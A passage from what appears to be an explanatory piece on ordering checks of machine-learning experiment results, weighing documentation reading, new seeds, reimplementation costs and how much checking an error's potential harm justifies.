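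Some situations justify a different order. If the data contains unexplained codes, someone should read its documentation first, because a misunderstanding like error C can pass almost every other check. If the reported gap is small and runs take little time or compute, new seeds should come first, because if the gap disappears, there may be no result left to check.

The order also changes when someone has already done part of a check. If runs cost $10, having a finished specification lowers the cost of reimplementation from $287 to $127 per error, which would put it third in the budget. Many papers need ablations and several seeds anyway, and checking those runs for identical weights or suspiciously equal scores takes only a few minutes.

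How far down the list to go depends on how much harm an undetected error would do. Spending $1,000 to find one more error is easy to justify if a company will use the 91% figure to decide whether to spend $100,000 on the next training run, but hard to justify for an exploratory plot that nobody will use again.
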